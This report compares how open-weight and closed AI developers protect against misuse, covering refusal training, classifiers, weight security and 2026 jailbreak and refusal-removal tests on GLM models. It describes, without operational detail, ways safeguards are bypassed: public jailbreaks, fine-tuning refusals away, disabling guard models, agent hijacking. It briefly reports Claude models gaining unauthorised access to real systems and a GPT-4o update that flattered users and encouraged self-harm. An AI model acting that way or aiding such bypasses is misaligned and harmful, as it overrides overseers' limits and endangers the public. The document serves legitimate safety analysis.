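# Benchmarking Open-Weight AI Developers Against Closed Developers' Safeguards

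## Open-weight and closed developers, and the safeguard benchmark

Companies that build large AI models release them in one of two ways. Some keep the model closed, running it on servers that they or a licensed host control and selling access through an app or a programming interface. Others release an open-weight model, a set of files that anyone can download, run and change. The choice matters for safety because many of the protections that closed developers rely on run on the server with the model, while a downloaded copy runs on a computer the developer doesn't control. This makes it hard to compare how well developers protect the public.

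### What it means to publish weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers that are adjusted during training, a slow and expensive process, until the model's output is useful. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, runs them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights, and turns the result back into text. The weights encode the model's knowledge of subjects such as Portuguese and organic chemistry, as well as its tendency to refuse certain requests. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two Apple desktop machines with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model.

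Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without telling anybody, fine-tune it (train it further on examples they choose) and pass on the result. Much of this is good. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can host the model privately, so no data goes to the developer. They can build on it without worrying that the provider will change or retire it. Some safety research also needs direct access to the weights.

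An open-weight release shares less than an open-source one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This omission hardly matters for misuse, since the weights are what a person needs to repurpose a model.

A developer cannot withdraw open weights once it has published them. It can delete the files from its own page but not from other people's machines, and anyone with a copy can upload it again. Licences do little to make up for this loss of control. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence expressly forbade it. A closed developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can change the service for everyone the same day, whereas an open-weight developer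 can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

Safeguards work at two levels. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights, such as trained refusals or the absence of dangerous knowledge. System-level safeguards run outside the model on the host's servers, such as classifiers that screen requests and account monitoring. When a developer publishes the weights, users get only the model-level safeguards and can try to train them away. Companies that host an open-weight model for paying customers can add their own screening, but customers can avoid it by downloading the weights.

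### Judging a developer by its peers

One way to decide whether a developer does enough is to look at what others in its field do. A safeguard benchmark is the level of protection derived from this comparison. (In AI, "benchmark" usually means a test of ability, but here it means a reference point.) Someone has to choose how high to set it. It can be set at the leaders' level, which is what the most careful developers do, or at the industry median, which is what the developer in the middle of the field does.

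A benchmark set at the leaders' level can differ greatly from one set at the median. Suppose seven developers have models of similar ability. Three keep their weights private and screen requests for help with weapons, while the other four publish their weights and rely on trained refusals. The benchmark includes screening if it is set at the leaders' level, but not if it is set at the median, where the four open-weight developers pass because they are the majority.

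British safety law has used a similar comparison for decades. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that this means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and that an owner may leave out a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace regulator, gives its staff two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). Spending £1 million to prevent five employees from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Inspectors seldom need to make this calculation and usually compare an employer's measures with relevant good practice, meaning the standards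 that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law in that kind of case. An employer may use other measures if it shows that they control the risk at least as well.

The same HSE guide calls it a fallacy that a strict practice becomes compulsory because a few employers have adopted it, and tells inspectors not to enforce such a practice until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. But HSE does not simply adopt the median practice either. *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) treats good practice as a minimum, and warns that the minimum may not be enough where a single event could harm large numbers of people. In high-consequence cases, it gives sound engineering more weight than arguments that failure is improbable. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* notes that the standard can also rise, because new technology may make a stricter measure reasonably practicable. HSE (2025)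 is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, so the wording may change, but the 1949 judgment does not depend on them.

The analogy with AI is weakest on recognition. HSE can say which practices count, but Özcan and colleagues found in mid-2025 that the AI industry had no commonly adopted standard for deciding whether to publish weights, and that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Some laws and codes do bind developers, but a safeguard benchmark for open releases remains a standard of comparison and not a legal test, so anyone who invokes it has to justify how high they set it.

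HSE's rule about substitutes carries over better. An open-weight developer can't enforce a server-side classifier on other people's computers, and it has no reason to protect its weights from theft once it has released them. Marking it down for each missing item would settle the dispute by definition. HSE's approach would let the developer use a different safeguard if it can show that the substitute lowers the same risk by at least as much.

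### Who publishes what in late 2026

Most of the capable open-weight models come from China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, V4.1-Flash from DeepSeek and Qwen3.8 from Alibaba. In November, Moonshot also released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the model in the three-trillion-parameter class, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) ranks it as the world's largest open model. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, according to the fuller Chinese version of that article, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026).

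Elsewhere there are fewer open-weight developers, but the number is growing. The French company Mistral became known for its open-weight models. In the United States, the startup Thinking Machines launched its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, a regular survey of new releases, Brand and Lambert (2026) also highlight Nvidia's Nemotron models and Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the startup Reflection. Licences vary widely. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, while Meta attaches commercial terms to Muse Spark Open.

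It is tempting to sort companies into an open camp and a closed camp, and several of the largest do not fit. The research group Epoch AI records for many of the models it rates whether users can get the weights or only a service. Its records, together with Meta's announcements, put four big developers on both sides:

| Developer | Weights published | Service only at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Glimmer (August 2026), Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Muse Spark (April 2026) |
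| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | Qwen3-Max (September 2025) |

Open-weight models are often the smaller ones. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and, as Davison reports in *Meta launches open AI model* (2026), fits on a home computer with a single consumer graphics card. But size no longer reliably separates open models from closed ones, and a closed model can become open. Muse Spark 1.2 was at first available only as a service, and its weights followed in October (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Until it releases the weights, a developer in this position has all the options of a closed one, including not releasing them.

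A company can publish the weights of some models and keep others closed, so "open-weight developer" describes a company only in relation to the models whose weights it publishes. OpenAI, for example, is an open-weight developer when it releases gpt-oss and a closed developer when it sells access to GPT-5.5.

### How far open models trail, and why it matters

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They give both the same tests, find the closed model that the open one matches, and count the time between their release dates.

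AISI did this for cyberattack skills in July 2026 and found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a cipher, which range in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as the best closed models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The upper end comes from longer exercises in which a model must work through a simulated network alone. On one of them, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than both GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and not at the frontier even when it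 was released. The 4 to 7 month gap therefore applies only to the best open model. AISI also has less confidence in the network results because it has fewer of those exercises.

There was reason to doubt that the gap would stay so small. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would repeat them. At first open models did not. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it well short of the newest closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it averaged 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the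 software that runs Chrome's JavaScript, it never gained full control of the target, which the strongest models did in 20 attempts on average.

By the autumn, open developers had largely made up this ground. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, placed GLM-5.3 about half a year behind the closed frontier. In December, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), based on tests in three new and better-defended simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and released the weights in November, so the lag is four months counting to the launch or five counting to the weights' release. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

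The lag in general ability looks a little shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The May gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The cyber gap shrank between 2025 and mid-2026 and has stayed roughly the same since, while the general gap has hardly changed, so these measurements do not support the common claim that open models are steadily catching up. AISI cautions that the cyber figures do not carry over to other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

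A lag of this length matters because many developers tie safeguards to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their policy requires stronger protection. Closed models reach the threshold first, so their developers decide what the protection looks like, and an open model reaches it a few months later. Mythos Preview is the clearest case so far. Anthropic judged its ability to build complete software exploits too dangerous for general release and gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Lee and Barry's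 independent estimate is only slightly less favorable to GLM-5.3.

Measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones in months probably understates the risk of misuse. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure raw ability, but the public versions have them switched on. A weaker open model that complies can be more useful than a stronger closed one that does not to someone whose requests those safeguards would block. The open model is often cheaper too. A long attack run of 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, and by its estimate would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users to build working one-click exploits for six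 releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

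## Which safeguards remain once the weights are public

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to their *System Card* (2026), the safety report Anthropic published with them. Anyone can pay to use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. The restrictions that keep the public from using the full abilities of Mythos 5.1 are therefore outside the weights. If Anthropic published the weights, anyone who downloaded them would have Mythos 5.1 or a model with even looser safeguards.

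### Model-level and system-level safeguards

The refusals that Anthropic trained into the shared weights are model-level safeguards, and the classifiers that make Fable 5.1 stricter are system-level ones, but the two levels mix. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it did better on claude.ai, Anthropic's own app. There, Anthropic starts every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that cover safety. Someone who runs a private copy writes the system prompt themselves. OpenAI mixes the levels more deliberately. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained GPT‑6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The ability to be stricter is in the weights, but OpenAI supplies the flag, and nobody would flag the owner of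 a downloaded copy. Testing an open-weight model through its developer's website can therefore make it look safer than the file that people download.

Capability tests, published policies and incident reports are company practices that don't depend on where the model runs, so they belong to neither level. The table sorts a leading closed developer's safeguards by what happens to them once other people have copies of the weights.

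| Group | Safeguard | Main threat | Does it need control of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer can match | Refusal training | People who simply ask for harmful help | No, copies carry it |
| Any developer can match | Training-data filtering | People who get past the refusals | No, copies carry it |
| Any developer can match | Dangerous-capability tests | Releasing a model without knowing what it can do | No |
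| Any developer can match | Published risk policy | Standards that slip unnoticed | No |
| Any developer can match | Incident reporting | Failures that recur because outsiders never hear of them | No, but the developer has to learn of the incident |
| Any developer can match | Weight security before release | Theft or sabotage of an unreleased model | Yes, and the developer still has it |
| Own hosted service only | Input and output classifiers | People who trick the model out of refusing | Yes, the developer must run the model |
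| Own hosted service only | Identity checks and account bans | Unvetted or known bad users | Yes, the developer must run the model |
| Own hosted service only | Misuse monitoring | Harmful projects split into innocent-looking requests | Yes, the developer must run the model |
| Own hosted service only | Screening of fine-tuning requests | Customers who want to train refusals away | Yes, the developer must run the training |
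| Own hosted service only | Patching | Newly found tricks and flaws | Yes, the developer must run the model |
| Lapses for downloaded copies | Keeping the weights secret | Theft by people who would run the model unscreened | Yes |
| Lapses for downloaded copies | Withdrawal | Dangers that come to light after launch | Yes |

An open-weight developer can still use classifiers, bans and monitoring for customers of its own service, but these safeguards don't cover downloaded copies. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer keep them secret or withdraw the model. Shutting down its own service leaves the downloaded copies in place.

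How much these losses matter depends on how dangerous the model is. Anthropic protects its weaker models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) and its stronger ones at ASL-3. Its February 2026 risk report lists the ASL-2 protections as a usage policy, refusal training, checks on fine-tuning and channels for reporting problems. An open-weight developer can match most of these fairly easily. ASL-3 adds real-time classifiers, vetting for users who want exemptions from them, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks (tricks that make a model answer what it should refuse), searches for jailbreaks and access keys on the dark web, rapid response, and stronger security against weight theft. Nearly all of these additions depend on Anthropic running the model, so an open-weight developer has great difficulty keeping up with the leading developers on a strong model.

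### What any developer can match

The most familiar safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining examples of harmful requests. Refusal training can still improve a good deal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. An open-weight developer could train for a similar gain, which would remain in the weights until someone fine-tuned the model to undo it. But Anthropic doesn't rely on refusals alone for its stronger models, noting that well-known universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, get past the refusals of most models without classifiers.

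Developers can filter documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data, so that the model has little to reveal even if someone gets past its refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names this as one of the two most important techniques for open releases. It also notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into such filtering but have not published enough to show how well it works. Anthropic's system card mentions only that the company used "several data cleaning and filtering methods". The leading closed developers have not set a clear standard for filtering, and an open-weight developer that filtered thoroughly and published the results could well be ahead of them.

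The institute's other choice is an audit with full access to the weights, a demanding kind of dangerous-capability test. Developers usually run such tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have not trained to refuse. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 included long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two of them, above the 0.80 that the company treats as notable. Anthropic concluded that the model might significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon, and applied the protections it reserves for that case. OpenAI did much the same for cyberattacks with its model Astra. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, so the company put it in its "Critical" category and delayed parts of its development and release.

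Any developer can run these tests, but they protect people only if the developer acts on the results. A closed developer can respond to a worrying result by tightening its classifiers or limiting who can use the model. An open-weight developer has fewer options, so the same result bears directly on whether to publish the weights at all. An open-weight developer also has to consider what the model could do after other people modify it.

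A published risk policy sets out in advance which results call for which protections. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, and a company that publishes its weights can write one too. But a company can also change its own policy. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security has to stop, and by February 2026 it had dropped the specific lists of required controls in earlier versions as "overly rigid". Because the policy was public, outsiders could at least see that the standard had changed.

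Publishing a model's weights makes it harder for the developer to report misuse by the public. The developer can still report incidents from its own or its partners' tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three such incidents, disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. But an open-weight developer has no records of how people use downloaded copies, whereas a closed developer has records of what its customers did. Paying outsiders to look for misuse can make up some of the difference. Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, has averaged more than 100 active participants a month, and hires firms to search the dark web for jailbreaks and markets in stolen keys. An open-weight developer could hire the same firms to look for harmful versions of its model. It could then warn people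 and improve the next release, but it couldn't switch off the harmful versions.

### What works only on a developer's own service

The classifiers on a closed service are smaller AI systems that read the user's request and the model's answer during the conversation, and stop the answer if either looks dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets them to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still doesn't reach the most dangerous material. When Fable 5's classifiers trigger, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

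Identity checks help when classifiers can't judge a request from its text alone. A question about a virus may be routine from a vaccine researcher but alarming from someone else. Anthropic therefore exempts some customers from its classifiers after vetting them manually. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them, not counting government users with security clearances. OpenAI also tightens the rules for accounts it considers risky. An open-weight developer can ask for a name before a download, but whoever downloads the file can pass it on to people who never gave their names.

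Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. Someone planning a cyberattack can divide the work into steps that each look innocent, and a classifier that sees one step at a time may let them all through. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to its strongest models. Its evidence, as described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is, was that criminals had used stolen accounts or keys to attack its customers, and that it had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Yet in February Anthropic had given less priority to reviewing past conversations for weapons-related jailbreaks, because it hadn't found the results useful enough. Because leading developers' practices change, a benchmark based on them needs a date.

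A closed developer that lets customers fine-tune its models, or train them further, can screen their requests. Anthropic filters the customer's training data for harmful material and runs automated tests to see whether the finished model still refuses as it should. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can do the same training on their own machine or a rented one, where nobody checks the data.

Closed developers' safeguards also fail sometimes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons were off on contractor traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, about 50,000 people had this access, and the setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped the logging of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found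 no evidence of worrying misuse. It would be unfair to hold open-weight developers to safeguards that closed developers describe on paper but run with gaps. But Anthropic could turn its classifiers back on when it discovered the mistake, which a developer cannot do for a model that people have already downloaded.

An open-weight developer with its own paid service can run every safeguard in this group on that service. If it doesn't, it falls short of the leaders, and publishing the weights is no excuse. A blocked customer can download the model instead, so the value of screening depends on how hard the model is to run. Few people would buy the hardware for a very large model just to avoid a refusal. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the chips needed to run DeepSeek v3 locally cost at least $256,000, not counting the servers, and that the cheapest setup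 for Llama 3.1 405B cost about $200,000.

Hardware requirements are a weak barrier to determined users. Solaiman and colleagues note that renting machines is often easier than buying them, and that small models distilled from a larger one (trained to imitate it) can run on a personal computer. Muse Spark Open, though larger than either of the models they priced, fits on two desktop machines. Screening on the developer's own service still stops people who lack the skill or patience to set up their own copy, and they may be a large share of those who would misuse a model casually. It does little to stop a small group prepared to spend weeks on a weapon.

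### Guard models that come with the weights

Some open-weight developers also publish a classifier. Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, has released Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models that label prompts and answers by how safe they are. A guard model can do the same work as a closed developer's classifier, and could even be the same program, but whoever runs the open-weight model, rather than its developer, decides whether to use the guard.

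On a closed service, a request has to get past the classifiers before the customer sees a full answer, and the customer controls only what they type. Someone who downloads a model and its guard classifier controls every step. They don't need a jailbreak, because they can delete the line of code that calls the guard or never install it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that filters like these are trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model, but that releasing them can be very valuable.

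Many people who run open-weight models want the protection of a guard model. A bank that uses an open-weight model to answer customers' questions, for example, has good reason to keep the guard on, and its customers can't turn it off because the model runs on the bank's computers. For those customers, the guard is a server-side classifier. The UK AI Security Institute says external safeguards can also prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated misusers. A guard model can therefore be equivalent to a closed developer's safeguard when the likely wrongdoer is a customer of whoever runs the model, but it offers no protection when the wrongdoer runs the model.

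Even the bank gets somewhat less protection than a closed developer's customers. An attacker can also download the guard and practise against it in private for as long as they like, whereas attempts on a closed service leave traces. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak of Fable 5. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, which only works if it can see the attempts. If someone gets past the guard, the bank also has to notice that a better version exists and install it.

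### Patching and withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government put export controls on it, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of its safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

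The danger in this case seems to have been small. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. But Anthropic did not need to know that on 12 June, because it could withdraw the model, investigate for two weeks and restore it with a fix. An open-weight developer that learns of a problem after publication cannot recall the weights people have already downloaded, whatever its investigation finds.

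Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The UK AI Security Institute notes that taking down a model's files still slows its spread, and that a developer can make a harmful version obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. This works best on people who had no wish to misuse the model.

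### Weight security: failed or inapplicable?

Weight security needs closer attention than the other safeguards because many of them depend on it. Classifiers and account bans stop a criminal only if the criminal has no private copy of the model. Anthropic lists ten main controls for its ASL-3 models. Some make the weights hard to reach, for example by requiring a second employee to approve access and by rejecting requests from outside approved networks. Others make the weights hard to copy out, for example by limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. The files run to several terabytes, so this limit gives security staff more time to notice a theft.

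These controls are meant to stop criminal gangs, activist hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic does not claim that they would stop a state programme that specifically targeted the company, or an employee with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says that no leading developer currently meets that higher standard. A capable state might therefore steal a closed model anyway. Publication makes the most difference to people who could never have stolen the weights, including the individuals and small groups with few resources that Anthropic's analysis of known biological and chemical weapons focuses on.

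Weight security is hard to score for a developer that publishes its weights. A failing mark would condemn every open release, including that of a small model that could hurt no one. But marking the safeguard inapplicable without assessing anything further is too generous, because a developer could then remove one of the most demanding items from the list simply by publishing.

A control should be considered separately from the risk it reduces. Security against weight theft has no purpose after publication, but the risk that people will run the model without screening remains, and has grown. As under the rule on substitutes in British safety law, the developer should have to show that something else reduces that risk by as much. This is easy for a weak model, since there is little risk to reduce. Anthropic believes that its ASL-2 models would add little catastrophic risk even if dangerous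 people had full access to them. For a model that Anthropic would place in ASL-3, calling the control "inapplicable" settles only the question of theft, and the developer still has to explain what will protect the public from everyone the control would have kept out.

Weight security applies fully to an open-weight developer until it publishes the weights. Someone who steals an unfinished model can release it before the developer has finished testing it. The thief may also find something more dangerous than the planned release, such as a helpful-only version. For Astra, OpenAI isolated its development systems more strictly and encrypted checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and an open-weight developer can do the same.

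A developer that releases a model in steps may wait days before publishing the weights, as Moonshot planned for Kimi K3, or months. If the delay is meant to give defenders time to repair their software, a theft of the weights in the meantime defeats its purpose. How well a developer can contain a breach depends on what the intruder gets. In April 2026, ai.rud.is reports, contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of discovering it and says that nobody accessed the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model.

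Companies keep some models internal. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes one that is more capable than Mythos 5, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic has no plans to ship it. Developers that publish only some of their weights can be compared on equal terms with any closed developer for the models they hold back. Thieves have much more reason to steal weights that a company considers too dangerous or too valuable to publish than weights it is about to release.

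Some of these controls remain useful after publication. Anthropic worries about attackers who manipulate a model as well as those who steal it, and Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass through many parties, any of which could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If an intruder altered the official files before or after release, anyone who then downloaded the model from the developer's own page would get the altered version. Requiring a second employee to approve any change to those files helps prevent this.

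## Testing open and closed safeguards on one scale

Evaluators test a safeguard by sending a model harmful requests, plain or disguised, and counting how often it helps. In 2026, several organisations did roughly this, using the same requests for open-weight and closed models. A test that limits attackers to typing requests makes an open-weight model look safer than it is, because after release its attackers have the weights, while a closed model's attackers have only an account.

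### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its methods in unusual detail. CAISI used the Anthropic and OpenAI models through cloud services, with the same system-level safeguards the public gets. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on its own servers without adding any screening. It did not test Z.ai's hosted service and warns that results there might differ.

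This comparison measures each model by the protection an attacker would face. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to use Z.ai's website if it screens requests and a private copy of the model does not. But the comparison would be an unfair measure of how well Z.ai protects its own service.

Much security work is innocent, so CAISI first sent 30 hacking requests that each had a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

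In the second cyber test, CAISI gave the models 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model gets a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Each task allows up to 300 messages, and CAISI counted how many a model got through before it refused or a safeguard blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. UK AISI and CAISI similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

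In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were right, so a detailed but wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure even if it helped nobody.

GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried hijacked it. It also withstood more rounds of automated attack than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This kind of protection carries over to downloaded copies better than refusals do, because it protects the person running the copy, who has no reason to remove it.

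### Why two tests of the same model disagree

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also tested GLM-5.2. The model refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

This looks inconsistent with CAISI's first result, in which GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests. The results probably differ because of how the prompts were worded. CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, while its exploit tasks only described the work to be done, and the model attempted all of them. SaferAI's result seems closer to the one on exploit tasks. Attackers can leave out their motives, so the results on tasks are better evidence about misuse than the results on openly malicious requests.

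Opus 4.7's refusals have a drawback too, because a defender who needs to know whether a flaw is exploitable may make the same request as a criminal. Closed developers can reduce this problem by exempting vetted customers from their classifiers. A model that refused everyone would get the best score on a test that only counts refusals, so comparisons of safeguards should report how much legitimate work each one blocks as well as how much misuse it stops.

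### Why prompts alone give a lower bound

CAISI left every model's refusals intact and attacked the models only with prompts. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can also remove its refusals, so CAISI calls its results for these models a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. Misuse may be much easier than the test suggests.

The same test is more realistic for a closed model, because most of its attackers can only send it prompts. It can still overstate the model's safety, since an expert may find a better jailbreak than the public ones. It can also understate safety, because it counts only answers and a real attacker might lose their account partway through.

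Suppose an open-weight model and a closed one both refuse 95% of harmful requests. A customer of the closed model would face roughly that refusal rate unless they had a new jailbreak, but the figure applies to the open-weight model only for people who haven't tried to change their copy. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, reports that the model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests as released, but only 2% to 12% after Anthropic had altered the weights.

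Two models that do equally badly on the day of the test could do very differently over the following year. *Security Stress Test*, by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, found that a single fixed attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro could be reused across many requests, which lets people with little skill use it. A closed developer can block such an attack, but on existing copies of an open-weight model the attack works indefinitely.

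### GLM-5.3 and evidence from a competitor

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but didn't succeed against safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increased the cyber abilities available to malicious people, but that defenders could benefit from those abilities too.

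The range covers three techniques, which Vonk says Anthropic tried 50 times per variant. The one that worked 64% of the time needs only a conversation, so Anthropic could also try it on Claude, which refused. The other two, which worked 92% and 100% of the time, need more control over a model than Claude's customers have. Only the 64% figure therefore allows a direct comparison between the two models. The higher figures measure what an attacker gains from having the weights, so they are more relevant to deciding whether to publish weights but less useful for judging how well Z.ai trained its model to refuse.

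Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion that closed models are safer, and it designed the tests. Others have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is capable of hacking. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular, the firm's best result for an openly available model. The bypass rates come from Anthropic's own tests, but they are consistent with what CAISI found in GLM-5.2.

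CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It measured cyber ability with the American models' safeguards switched off, so its results can't be used to check Anthropic's bypass rates, but they do help show how much harm a bypass could do. By Vonk's account, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, with scores of 61.1% against 100% on ExploitBench and 9.4% against 44.4% on ExploitGym. The gap looks much smaller in Anthropic's figures, where GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56.

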